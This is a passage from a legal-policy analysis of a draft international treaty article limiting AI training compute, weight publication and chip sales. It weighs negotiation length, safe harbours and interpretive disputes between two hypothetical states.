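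Every case still leaves something to argue about. In four of them (the moved run, the subsidiary, the funded start-up and the chip sale), the argument is over what somebody knew or decided, and B will need evidence. In the other six, it is over the meaning of a word, which the parties could define before signing or the technical body could settle later with advance rulings. For spare parts, measuring replacements in H100-equivalents would be enough.

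B could accept the narrow reading on split runs without giving up much. If the company used its old model to write training data for a new one, the new model would start from zero and still have to stay below 10^24 FLOP.

The result for open weights reflects a practical limit. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using weights that developers have already released, but feasible to prevent large modifications to them. Paragraph 1 therefore covers only unpublished weights, and paragraph 3 sets a lower ceiling for further training of old models.

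Paragraph 2 decides none of the ten cases, but it is worth keeping for cases that nobody has thought of yet. If A's government gave a developer in H the collection of training data, knowing that the developer planned a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, none of the named acts would cover the gift, but paragraph 2 would if the data contributed substantially to the run.

### Slower talks and weaker exemptions

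Seven paragraphs take longer to negotiate than one sentence. START I took nine years of intermittent talks, as Scher and colleagues mention, and AI developers would keep making progress during talks that long. But delay doesn't depend only on length. New START had a protocol of well over a hundred pages, yet the two governments negotiated it in about a year, partly because they could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START I. The first AI treaty will have no such predecessor, so this objection is largely right about the full article.

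A and B could start with paragraphs 1, 3, 4 and 7. The first three decide eight of the ten cases, and paragraph 7 would keep early disputes private. Scher and colleagues likewise expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their draft, and leave many details to annexes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, too, each country settled the details of its inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Traders would have no safe harbours until the other paragraphs were added, but the knowledge requirement in paragraph 1 would protect most honest sellers.

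A longer text also gives lawyers more opportunities to exploit conflicts between paragraphs. For example, paragraph 3 does not count the original training of models that predate the treaty. Without the words "even if the training predates this treaty" at the end of the ban on publishing weights, A could argue that a 2025 model trained with 10^26 FLOP counted as having no training. Drafters would probably miss some such conflicts, and the only real protection is to test the text on many cases before signing.

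A more serious worry is that B could use paragraph 2 to undo the safe harbours in paragraph 6. Suppose a supplier in A delivers 4,000 H100s to an approved data centre in H, and the operator uses them for a forbidden run. B could argue that A knew this might happen. If that were enough for a breach, approval would not protect A, because anyone who sells that many chips knows that a buyer could misuse them.

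A would have a good answer even without the opening words of paragraph 6. Lawyers try to avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect, and according to Pellet, the International Law Commission considered this principle part of Article 31. The WTO panel relied on this principle when it refused to let each government decide for itself whether an emergency existed, since the listed conditions would then have limited no government. Suppliers are also protected until the date the technical body issues a written warning, so they do not have to guess what B thinks they knew.

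That certainty leaves B with more risk. With a veto like the one in the MIRI draft, A could block a warning about its own ally. A warning could also come too late, since a run can pass the limit within days. Paragraph 6 protects only deliveries, so A would still be responsible for the training if its company directed the run and A had not done what it reasonably could to stop it. But if a developer in H trained the model on its own, using approved chips, nobody would have broken the article. B would have to accept that risk or refuse to approve any large data centre in H.
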